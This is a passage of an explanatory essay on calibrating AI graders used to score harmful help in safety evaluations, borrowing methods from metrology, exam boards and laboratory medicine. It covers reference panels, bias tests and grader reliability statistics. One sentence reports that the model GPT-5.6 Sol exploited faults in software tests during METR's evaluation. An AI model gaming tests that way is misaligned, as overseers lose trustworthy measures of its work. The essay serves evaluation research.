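If one grader is equally likely to give a response a 3 or a 4, a grader whose severity is one unit higher is 2.7 times as likely to give it a 3 as a 4. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so it doesn't assume that the levels are equally spaced. It does assume that a strict grader is equally strict with every response. Severity is measured only relative to the other graders in the panel, so the model cannot detect whether all of them are too lenient.

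Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a public dataset. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers had 17 open-weight models rate the same summaries and fitted the two sets of ratings separately.

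The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Residual hardness is the average gap between the ratings a summary received on a criterion and those the fitted model predicted. It correlated at 0.145, so the hard cases for people and for AI graders were mostly different. A case counted as hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. On consistency, 74.7% of cases were hard for the AI graders and 50.8% for people. On coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%.

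Weak graders and noisy crowd ratings explained part of this. When Cong and colleagues kept only the expert ratings and the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for hardness. An evaluator who asks people to check only the cases where the AI graders disagree may therefore miss many that people would find difficult.

The AI panel also separated good summaries from bad more consistently than the human panel did, with a reliability of 0.95 against 0.86. It had 17 members against eight human raters, and larger panels tend to be more reliable. A panel can also be very consistent about something other than what the experts rate. It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety grading, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, the task was summarisation, and a large residual can mean that the Rasch model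 fits badly rather than that the case is hard.

### Moving grades onto the human scale

If a grader is merely too generous, an evaluator can translate its grades. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adapt a method that test developers use to put two exams on the same scale. They take a small set of items that both people and the grader have scored, and match each grade to the human grade at the same position in the ranking:

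g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of items that the grader scored j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human grade that reaches the same share. Suppose the grades are distributed like this (the figures are invented):

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The grader's 2 becomes a 1, because 10% of its grades are 2 or lower and 10% of the human grades are 1. Its 3 becomes a 2 and its 4 becomes a 3. Its 5 stays a 5, although people gave that grade to only 10% of the items. The grader gives a 5 to responses that people divide between 4 and 5, and no translation table can separate them.

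Subasic and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork tested 17 translation methods with four grader models on five datasets, all with five-point scales. Fourteen methods gave a statistically significant improvement over the raw scores, and quantile matching ranked best overall. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after translation. Quantile matching cannot improve the ranking because it never reverses the order of two grades.

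This is close to calibration in the metrologist's sense, because the evaluator corrects the grader's readings and leaves the grader unchanged. But the balance's correction came from comparing individual readings with a known mass, whereas quantile matching compares only overall distributions, so a grader that assigned grades at random in the right proportions would match perfectly. The table also depends on the mix of responses used to build it. An evaluator who builds one from the responses of a model that often gives harmful help should not apply it to a much safer model without checking.

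### What examiners accept

Exam boards have been deciding for years when a machine may score essays. The best-known thresholds come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), who suggest that the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70, and less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans. Testing organisations commonly also limit the difference in mean scores to 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations.

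ETS prefers to compare the machine with the human true score, the average a response would get from an unlimited number of qualified raters. Its statistic, PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean squared error), is 1 minus the ratio of the machine's mean squared error against true scores to the variance of those scores. Machine scores can mostly replace human ones when PRMSE is above 0.95, and there is little evidence that they measure the intended skill when it is below 0.70. ETS sets no universal threshold between those values. It asks for stricter thresholds where the stakes are higher or the machine's score counts for more, and advises the parties to agree on them before the evaluation. It also checks that subgroups of test takers are treated alike.

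England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is more cautious. Its rules do not allow AI as the sole or primary marker of a regulated qualification. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual by Joanna Williamson (not the Williamson above), explains why agreement with human marks is not enough. People usually disagree with each other because of individual judgement, but a machine can also differ from people systematically, and so disadvantage the same kind of candidate every time. Candidates who know a machine will mark their work may also write for the machine.

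Much of this suits safety grading. An evaluator can fix thresholds in advance, measure how well experts agree with one another, and check each language and type of harm separately. The threshold values transfer badly, because harmful responses can be rare. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and a grader catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.66% of the harmless ones. Its kappa is 0.70, and its mean differs from the experts' by 0.06 standard deviations. If two experts agree with each other at a kappa below 0.80, the grader passes all three rules. But it flags 1.55% of responses, which overstates the rate of harm by more than half.

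Exam boards can tolerate such errors partly because a candidate's result often combines many answers. ETS accepts lower thresholds when one answer counts for little. In a safety test, a single missed response may be the finding that matters, which is a reason to set limits on each error rate instead of on agreement. Exam boards also reuse similar questions with similar candidates. Ofqual's Williamson expects AI marking to be most viable there, because the repetition makes gathering evidence worthwhile. An evaluator who meets a new model every few months has less chance to benefit from such repetition.

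The laboratory with 120 flags uses its AI grader as the only marker, which Ofqual does not allow. It could instead use an alternative from Ofqual's paper, in which a person marks the same responses without seeing the AI's marks and a reviewer settles the discrepancies. Doing this for all 1,000 responses would cancel the saving in labour, so in practice the laboratory would do it for a sample.

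## Finding something to calibrate the grader against

The technician's reference weight is traceable through a chain of calibrations to the definition of the kilogram, and even there laboratories rely partly on agreement. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature. National institutes turn that definition into actual masses either by balancing a weight against an electromagnetic force or by working out how many atoms a silicon sphere contains. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, recall that in 2017 eight determinations of the constant differed by as much as four standard uncertainties, too much to attribute to chance. The international committee for mass therefore asked the institutes to adopt a shared "consensus value", which it updates after each comparison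 of their results.

Under the current value, which took effect on 1 March 2026, the old metal prototype is 12 µg lighter than a kilogram, with an uncertainty of 20 µg. The three comparisons averaged 14.9 µg lighter, but the committee limits each change to 5 µg to keep the value stable. The technician will never notice the uncertainty, because 20 µg in a kilogram is 2 µg in her 100 g weight, and the uncertainty on her certificate is 250 µg.

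The institutes could discover their disagreement because the two kinds of apparatus measure mass by different physical methods, neither of which depends on anyone's opinion of how heavy the object is. An evaluator who doubts an expert's label of "harmful" has no such method for checking it. She can ask another expert or another model, but that only gives her another judgement. A primary standard is a reference whose value does not come from comparison with another standard of the same kind, and nobody has one for harmful help.

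### What accreditation rules accept instead

*Metrological traceability of measurement results to the units of the International System* (2025), a policy from Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, quotes the ISO/IEC 17025 rule that a laboratory must calibrate equipment whose accuracy or uncertainty affects the validity of its results. A grader that produces every verdict falls under that rule.

Normally the calibration has to lead back to SI units. Clause 6.5 also covers cases where this is technically impossible. *Metrological Traceability*, an online outline of the clause, lists two kinds of acceptable reference:

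- certified values of reference materials from a competent producer;
- results of reference procedures, specified methods or consensus standards that are clearly described and accepted as fit for their intended use.

IAS (2025) gives the same choice to organisations that make reference materials or run comparisons between laboratories. OLAS is a little more lenient because it accepts cost as well as technical difficulty as a reason, but it wants all parties concerned to agree on the method. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, explains that the requirement is meant to give laboratories common references. A testing firm that labels its own private set of responses does little to provide these, even if it labels them carefully.

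For harmful help, a certified reference material would be a set of responses with certified labels, and a specified method would be a written procedure for labelling them. No accredited producer appears to offer such a set, so for now a laboratory would have to rely on the written procedure. The laboratory need not wait for a mature system of traceability. ILAC (2013), the international association of accreditation bodies, acknowledged that traceability in the chemical, medical and biological sciences was "still under development" in a policy for laboratories that its members were already accrediting. ILAC replaced that policy in 2020.

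### How laboratory medicine manages

Medical laboratories often can't measure a substance adequately by its mass. A hormone preparation, for example, may contain a mixture of similar molecules, and doctors care about its biological effect. NIBSC, the British institute that supplies over 95% of the World Health Organization's biological standards, says that to give such a substance a unit, a producer first fills many identical ampoules with one batch. Laboratories in several countries test the batch with different methods, and if it proves suitable, a WHO expert committee assigns it an arbitrary value in International Units (IU). The contents of the ampoule then define the unit.

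An arbitrary reference can still make laboratories agree more closely. The Center for Biosimilars article *Study Examines the Development of the First International Standard for Infliximab* describes how 26 participants in 15 countries measured the potency of the antibody drug infliximab. Their estimates varied significantly when each used its own standard, and less when they shared one.

The ampoules eventually run out, and laboratories test the replacement batch beside the old one to keep the unit's strength as constant as possible. NIBSC acknowledges that the new unit is not formally traceable to the first. WHO (2026) issued new recommendations on the whole process in May. If a set of reference responses became public, developers might train models on it, and those models might recognise the items. Its owner would have to keep the set private, as WHO mostly limits its standards to qualified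 laboratories, and replace it from time to time with some overlap between the old and new sets.

ISO 17511, the international standard for tracing medical test results, describes six types of calibration chain. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes what is at the top of each. The last column lists a suggested nearest equivalent for an AI grader.

| Top of the chain | Linked to SI units? | Nearest equivalent for harmful help |
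|---|---|---|
| A pure reference material and a reference procedure | Yes | None |
| A reference procedure that itself defines the measurand, as for enzyme activity | Yes | A panel procedure that defines "harmful" |
| A reference procedure that detects one part of a molecule, with a particular calibrator | Yes | A count of one component, such as correct steps |
| A calibrator with an internationally agreed value | No | An agreed set of labelled responses |
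| An international protocol that brings different instruments into line | No | An agreed way to translate between graders |
| A manufacturer's own arbitrary reference | No | A developer's own labelled set |

Most published graders, including JADES and JailMeter, are in the bottom row. This type of chain is legitimate, but Theodorsson says its maker must document the raw materials, the measurand and the procedure for assigning values in enough detail to prepare the next batch consistently.

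The enzyme example suggests a way round the missing primary standard. An enzyme's activity depends on the test conditions, so biochemists made the test procedure part of the definition. An evaluator could likewise define a harmful response as one that a panel of a stated kind, following a stated procedure, labels harmful. The panel's labels would then be correct by definition. But any qualified laboratory can reproduce an enzyme procedure, so for the definition to work the same way, two different panels would have to give nearly the same labels. The labels also wouldn't show that the responses are dangerous in the world, which someone would have to establish separately.

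ISO 17511 does not cover properties reported on nominal or ordinal scales (ISO, 2020), which excludes both a label of "harmful" and a severity rating from 1 to 5. An evaluator can therefore borrow the design of the chain but cannot claim conformity with the standard.

### Five candidate references

| Reference | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel that settles its disagreements | Expert hours for every item | Experts share blind spots and miss errors in long answers |
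| Program that checks the answer | Writing the check, then almost nothing | Only some properties are checkable, and the check may be wrong |
| Items built to a known quality | Writing time | Built items may differ from real ones |
| Later real-world outcomes | Months of waiting, or a trial | Outcomes are noisy, and some would be dangerous to wait for |
| A stronger AI model | Computing fees | The model needs calibrating too, and may share the grader's errors |

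Experts take a long time to judge AI answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers compared pairs of answers, taking an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers differed clearly in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were similar. At ten minutes a judgement, having three experts label each of the laboratory's 1,000 responses would take 500 hours of expert time, and a sample of 300 would take 150 hours. Human raters also disagree with each other, and the paper cites agreement rates of 66% and 63% in two well-known studies of AI answers.

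Real-world outcomes can be a poor standard for calibrating a grader. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), a study of AI graders that score the reasoning behind investment decisions, points out that returns arrive months or years later and owe much to luck. Experts cannot see the future either, so Chang and colleagues treat a human panel as another measuring instrument that needs testing. For harmful help, the closest thing to an outcome is a trial such as the one by Hong and colleagues, which was too small to measure uplift precisely.

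Items written to be correct or incorrect have known answers, so they don't need a panel to label them. For example, a chemist can write one response with a correct hazardous step and a second that is identical except that the step cannot work. The labels are right as long as she is right about the chemistry. Such pairs test whether the grader notices correctness, but they give little information about how often it errs on ordinary responses.

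A stronger model is the cheapest reference, but the weakest choice for the top of a calibration chain. If the laboratory checks its grader against a stronger model, the comparison shows how much the two agree. It becomes a calibration only after someone has compared the stronger model with something else, which makes that model an intermediate link in the chain.

### From expert panel to working grader

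The laboratory with 120 flags could build its chain as follows.

1. It writes a labelling procedure around its fixed definition of harmful help, with rules for who may serve on the panel and what they may look up.
2. Three experts label 300 of the responses independently, without seeing the AI grader's verdicts. They then discuss the items on which they differ, and the laboratory keeps both the original votes and the final labels.
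3. A second panel, which has not met the first, labels 60 of the same responses under the same procedure.
4. The laboratory stores the 300 responses as a reference set, with a certificate that states the definition, the panel's qualifications, each label and its doubtfulness, and the kinds of response for which the set is suitable.
5. It runs the complete grader configuration on the set and records how the grader's verdicts relate to the labels.
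6. It uses that relation to interpret the verdicts on all 1,000 responses.

Each link in the calibration chain adds uncertainty. If the second panel disagrees with the first on 6 of its 60 responses, about one label in ten depends on who sat on the panel, and comparing the grader with those labels cannot establish its error rates more finely than that. The sample of 300 adds chance variation, and the grader adds its own inconsistency. Running the grader more often does not reduce the uncertainty in the panel's labels.

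Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre and found that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark's data was created. They also note that the word "benchmark" comes from surveying, where it meant a mark cut into a surface as a reference for measuring heights. A surveyor could not use such a mark without knowing who had cut it and at what height.

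### References with errors in them

A reference can be wrong even when a program does the marking. SWE-bench Verified, one of the references in the table, is a set of programming tasks on which automated tests decide whether an AI model's solution is correct. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. It withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

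Together, these figures imply that at least 16% of all the tasks were faulty. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution their writers had not expected, a model that solved every task in its own way would score at most about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress may have seemed to slow partly because faulty tests limited the scores. The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, which raises scores.

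OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the audit covered the 731 public tasks and found four kinds of fault, including tests so strict that they demand a particular implementation. Even in mathematics, where one might expect an answer key to be beyond dispute, the research organisation Epoch AI has had to issue a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard problems.

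OpenAI also sells models that are scored on these tests, so it benefits when a failure turns out to be the benchmark's fault. The design of the first audit has the same bias. An auditor who looks only at tasks that models fail will find tests that reject good solutions but miss tests that accept bad ones, because those are among the tasks that models pass.

The same problem arises when an evaluator rechecks only the responses on which her grader and her reference labels differ. She also needs to recheck a random sample of the agreements, because the grader and the panel may have made the same mistake.

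Small error rates in a reference matter a great deal when harm is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the reference mislabels 5% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones. It then labels 140 responses as harmful, 95 correctly and 45 incorrectly. A perfect grader would flag only 95 of those 140, so the laboratory would conclude that the grader misses almost a third of the harmful responses.

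### Whether reference items behave like real ones

A correct reference can still be misleading. Medical laboratories test blood, which contains proteins, salts and fats that affect how an instrument responds to the substance being measured. A purified reference material lacks most of these, so an instrument that measures it perfectly may give a wrong result for a patient's sample. A reference material is commutable if it behaves like real samples, meaning that the results of two measurement procedures are related in the same way for both. Theodorsson notes that manufacturers often use pooled human samples for this reason and must show in a study that their calibrators are commutable. If the existing reference materials are unsuitable, ISO (2020) allows an international body to use a harmonisation protocol under a companion standard, ISO 21151.

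For an AI grader, everything in a response apart from its harm, such as its length, tone, language, disclaimers and layout, is like the blood's other ingredients. These features can affect scores considerably. Chang and colleagues wrote 50 correct investment rationales of at most 60 tokens (a few dozen words), each citing at least three relevant facts. A panel of three AI graders scored these 2.81 points lower than ordinary rationales on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that gap may be fair, since a rubric can reasonably reward fuller reasoning, but a set of short, tidy reference items would give a false picture of how such graders treat long ones.

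A reference set can also be easier than the cases the grader will face. Feng and colleagues built one set of answers from six models of very different ability and another from six attempts by a single model. AI graders were about three times as inconsistent on the second set. A reference set of blatant harms and obvious refusals would therefore make a grader look more reliable than it is on borderline cases.

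The laboratory can test commutability by having the panel and the grader judge both built and real responses. Suppose the panel has labelled 50 of each as harmful, and the grader flags 45 of the built ones but only 35 of the real ones (the figures are invented). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard uncertainty of about 8. The built responses are probably not commutable, and an evaluator who calibrated on them alone would believe that the grader catches 90% of harmful responses when it catches nearer 70% of the real ones. Drawing the reference set from real responses avoids most of this error, but the set is then commutable only with responses of that kind. A new model that writes in a different style needs a new check.

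### Estimating errors with no reference at all

Medical statisticians have long had to judge diagnostic tests without knowing who is really ill. Dawid and Skene (1979) considered the case where several clinicians give different answers about the same patients. Their method starts with a rough guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority opinion. It uses that guess to estimate how often each clinician errs, then re-estimates the true states, giving more weight to the reliable clinicians. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

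Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests can be enough if an investigator applies both to two groups with different rates of disease. Two yes-or-no graders can produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 100%, so each group supplies three independent figures and two groups supply six. The unknowns also number six: the rate of harm in each group, and each grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful responses that it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged). If each grader does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the equations have one sensible solution.

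Both methods need a further assumption, which is that the graders err independently once the truth is fixed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and 30 of those hide the harm in a way that fools every grader. Three graders each catch 90% of the other 70, independently, and never flag a harmless response. The laboratory would see roughly this:

| Verdicts | Responses |
|---|---|
| All three graders flag | 51 |
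| Two flag | 17 |
| One flags | 2 |
| None flag | 930 |

The Dawid–Skene method would estimate that 70 responses are harmful and that each grader catches 90% of them, when in fact 100 are harmful and each grader catches 63%. The wrong estimate fits the data perfectly because the verdicts don't distinguish the 30 harmful responses that every grader misses from the 900 harmless ones. Adding a fourth grader with the same blind spot would only make the laboratory more confident in that estimate.

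Graders that learned from similar text are likely to make the same mistakes, even if different companies built them. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the three graders came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and agreed well overall, with an average weighted kappa of 0.72. If the panel's score was the plain average of the three, the 2.81-point drop for short rationales means that all three marked them down, because each grader could lower its score by at most 4 points and two alone could lower the average by at most 2.67. Combining AI graders with human experts gives these methods a better chance, since the two groups find different cases hard, as Cong and colleagues saw with news summaries.

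Another way to test a grader without labels is to look for contradictions in its verdicts. Feng and colleagues had AI graders compare all 15 pairs of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They measured the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the preferences to form a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. The best models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Human raters did so on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

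Across 13 models, these measures ranked the graders much as two labelled benchmarks did, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. The higher correlations are with RewardBench2, which also supplied some of the questions, so that agreement is partly built in. A rank correlation helps an evaluator choose among graders, but it doesn't measure how often the chosen one is wrong. Inconsistency is good evidence against a grader, but consistency is only weak evidence in its favour, because a grader that called every pair a tie would pass both checks without a single contradiction.

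A harm grader can be checked in similar ways. Its verdict should stay the same when a response is translated or its layout changes, and adding a correct hazardous step to the response should never lower the severity rating.

### When no expert can judge the answer

If the assessed system proposes a chemical route that no chemist on the panel recognises, the experts can judge whether it looks plausible but not whether it works. They may even agree with one another because a fluent explanation impresses them all. The calibration chain then has no reference at its top, and a larger panel of similar experts would not provide one.

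Programmatic checks hold up best, because a program can verify a proof regardless of how it was found. Taylor's argument for tools with built-in formal checks rests on this. Software is harder to check because a capable system may exploit faults in the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation. Real outcomes also hold up. A specialist laboratory could try the route under containment, but the cost would limit this to a handful of responses.

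Test items with planted errors are still partly useful when experts cannot judge a whole response. A chemist can introduce an error into a step she understands and see whether the grader notices, but this doesn't test the grader on the steps she doesn't understand. A balance calibrated up to 200 g has no certified accuracy at 2 kg. Similarly, calibrating a grader on answers that experts can judge doesn't establish its accuracy on answers they can't.

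The laboratory can at least estimate how quickly calibration becomes less reliable as questions get harder. It could ask people with school-level science to label responses that trained chemists can check, calibrate the grader with those labels, and then use the chemists' judgments to measure the calibration's error. Researchers on the supervision of advanced AI call this design "sandwiching", because the system's ability lies between that of the two groups. If the error grows steadily as the chemistry gets harder, the laboratory has reason to widen the uncertainty for answers the chemists can't check, although this doesn't prove that the trend continues.

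An evaluator can also make a weaker claim. Experts who can't tell whether a route works can still tell whether it gives specific quantities and an order of steps. The laboratory would then be measuring how detailed a route is instead of how dangerous it is, and would have to say so in its report.

If the laboratory wants to keep danger as the measurand, it can give the panel a third label for responses that nobody can judge. Suppose the panel reads all 1,000 responses, confirms 62 as harmful and cannot judge another 40. Even if the panel's other labels are right, the laboratory can say only that the rate lies between 6.2% and 10.2%. Anyone making a safety decision that depends on whether the rate is below 8% would have to wait for a trial or a programmatic check, or assume the rate is 10.2%. As the assessed systems improve, more responses will fall into the third group and the range will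 widen.

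## Measuring the grader's systematic errors

The technician found her balance's bias by weighing one reference weight ten times. A grader needs more tests than that, because its verdicts can depend on features that have nothing to do with harm. Once the laboratory has its 300 labelled responses, it can run five:

| Test | What the laboratory does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Sends the same call several times | Random variation |
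| One changed feature | Alters a response's length, tone or layout but not its content | Sensitivity to that feature |
| Swapped order | Shows two responses as A and B, then as B and A | A preference for one position |
| Exact duplicates | Shows the same text as both A and B | Preferences with no basis |
| Reference grades | Compares verdicts with the panel's labels, overall and by group | False flags and missed cases |

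The swap and duplicate tests are for graders that compare two responses. Evaluators use these graders to decide which of two models answers better, and most research on grader bias concerns them. The laboratory's harm grader reads one response at a time, so the laboratory has to adapt both tests.

### Repeating the same call

A grader's repeatability is how closely its verdicts agree when the same configuration grades the same transcript again within a short time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured it by sending each item three to five times with response caching switched off. With caching on, a server can return its stored answer, which makes the agreement perfect but meaningless. Repeatability also depends on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. In studies the paper reviews, graders gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at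 temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Reproducibility is agreement between results under changed conditions, which for a grader could be another day, another laboratory, another hosting company or a reworded prompt that aims at the same measurand. It is usually worse than repeatability, and a laboratory cannot measure it just by repeating its own calls.

Neither property shows whether the verdicts are right. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders, so a grader that ignored position would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed that rate by 12.5 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, yet both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves. A grader that always picked the first answer would have perfect repeatability and the largest possible position bias.

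Some evaluators borrow reliability statistics from educational testing, which look informative. One of these, KR-20, shows how consistently the items on a test rank the candidates, and it can be calculated from a single run without knowing the correct verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines what KR-20 measures when an AI does the grading. Zhu assembled 210 short science answers from known points, so the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each answer against a ten-point checklist.

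On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the grader and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, so a flawless grader would have had almost the same mediocre score. The grader was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present, but KR-20 did not reveal this. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

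Zhu makes a similar objection to the item-response test of grader reliability, which treats a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot serve as a grader. Because the test varies the prompt, its reliability value partly reflects the grader, but it also depends on the spread of the responses. An evaluator who has reference labels can calculate the same statistic from them and report both values. Zhu's experiment used one model and 13 usable questions, but the argument about what the statistics measure doesn't depend on either.

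### Changing one feature at a time

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CALM, the best-known catalogue of grader biases, which tests for 12. For most, they took two answers, one better than the other, and changed something that should not affect the verdict. They padded the worse answer, gave it an invented citation, or told the grader that 90% of people preferred it. Then they counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

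The six graders of 2024 kept their verdict in 57% to 83% of cases when the order of the answers was swapped, and in 88% to 98% of cases when the worse answer was made longer. Some of the changes after a swap were ordinary inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo kept 82% of its verdicts after a swap and 86% when it received an identical prompt twice, so the swap itself accounted for about 4 points. For ChatGPT the figures were 57% and 91%, a gap of 34 points.

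Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, turn that subtraction into their main measure:

excess = share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition − share that survive the change

They call a grader biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points. They also fixed a flaw in CALM's data, which always showed the better answer first, so a grader that favored the first answer would have looked accurate.

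Lukassen and colleagues reran nine of the 12 tests on graders from 2024 and 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. **Position** hardly affected the 2026 language-model graders. Norman and colleagues found more mixed results in the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split, but GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away and DeepSeek V3.2 was 9.4.

Position bias depends on the task as well as the model. Norman and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 only 4.1 points from an even split between positions on general chat questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on news summaries and found 908 cases in which position biased its verdict. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these cases and the first in both orders in only one. The rest followed no clear pattern. An evaluator can't assume that a published figure for a model's position bias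 holds for her own prompt and material.

**Length** bias is harder to settle. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length, below 0.011 for all 21 graders. But a grader that rewarded padding in some cases and penalized it in others could also produce a correlation near zero. A grader that penalizes padding makes errors only when the better answer is padded, so Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer as well as the worse one. Even then, a changed verdict may be fair, because the answers in each pair were equally correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer, an advantage that padding can remove.

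**Tone** had the largest effect on factual questions in 2024. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed the verdict 19 to 34 percentage points more often than repetition did. The effect is now severe in typed decision models, newer graders that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Evaluators have a reason to switch to these models because they are 37 times cheaper than the language-model graders of 2026. Their probabilities can also be well calibrated in the machine-learning sense, but Lukassen and colleagues found that this did not protect them from bias.

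The laboratory can use the same subtraction on single responses. It might take 100 responses, add a polite disclaimer to a copy of each, and send the grader the originals twice and the edited copies once. If 96 verdicts stay the same on repetition and 81 stay the same with the disclaimer (invented figures), the excess change from the disclaimer is 15 percentage points. The laboratory should also record the direction of each change, because changes that all go to "not harmful" lower the flag rate, while changes in both directions partly cancel out.

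### Graders that score their own work

Ye and colleagues measured self-preference by comparing the score a model gave its own answer with the score other models gave the same answer. The gaps ranged from about 1% to 16%. This design can't distinguish a grader that favours itself from one that scores all answers generously. The error also doesn't reflect the direction of the gap, so ChatGPT received an error of 8.9% even though it rated its own answers lower than the other models did (5.21 against 5.72).

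Later studies suggest that much of the graders' apparent self-preference came from how researchers measured it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four landmark papers with 16 models and nine datasets, using a baseline that allows for the graders' uncertainty. That uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a negative one.

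A model's own answers also carry its style and may be better than other models' answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a common pool. Self-preference disappeared when the graders did not know which model had made each selection. Graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

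Removing every model name from the transcript, including any the assessed model mentions, is an easy precaution, but it may not eliminate a grader's preference for similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which graders favoured models from the same family or models that behaved like them. If the grader and the assessed model come from the same developer, an evaluator can regrade a sample with another developer's model and send the disagreements to the expert panel.

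### Exact duplicates as a blank sample

A chemist who measures lead in water also tests a lead-free sample, called a blank, to find the instrument's background reading. For a grader that compares two responses, the closest equivalent is a pair of identical texts, where the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, call any other verdict dark current, after the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness.

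Usami and colleagues' main experiment used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public dataset that labels some answers to each question as better than others. The grader compared the better answer with an exact copy of that answer, and then with a worse answer of similar length, in both orders. They tested two models with two prompts. The neutral prompt asked for the better answer and allowed a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. The strict prompt told the grader to pick a winner only if one answer had a material advantage.

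They set two requirements beforehand. The data had to show that the grader preferred one of two duplicates less than 5% of the time. The grader also had to pick the better answer often enough that the lower 95% confidence limit for its success rate was at least 75%, with ties counted as misses.

| Grader and prompt | Preferences between duplicates | Picked the better answer | Lower limit | Met both requirements |
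|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | No |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | No |

All four combinations had a perfect blank (0 of 102), though the true rate could still be as high as 2.9%. Both strict prompts missed the usefulness requirement, but the one used with Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a point. With Qwen2.5-32B, the strict prompt raised the number of ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons and reduced wrong picks from 35 to 16. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong pick is than a tie.

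An earlier exploratory experiment with Qwen2.5-32B shows the same trade-off more sharply. Usami and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, so that a tie was correct. The strict prompt cut false preferences from 25.8% to zero. But it also cut correct picks from 94% to 50% when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the smallest gap they tested. The experiment had only ten invented tasks, so the exact figures matter less than the direction. A grader that answered "tie" to everything would pass every duplicate test, so an evaluator also has to test pairs with a known difference.

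A grader's false preference rate can depend on what the blank contains. Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only texts. The pooled rate of 67% doesn't describe its behaviour on either kind of blank. Formatting can also spoil a test, regardless of the grader's judgement. When Usami and colleagues tested Devstral Small 2, their parser rejected 211 of its 612 replies because they were wrapped in code formatting. They had fixed the parser's rules in advance, so they withheld all of that model's results.

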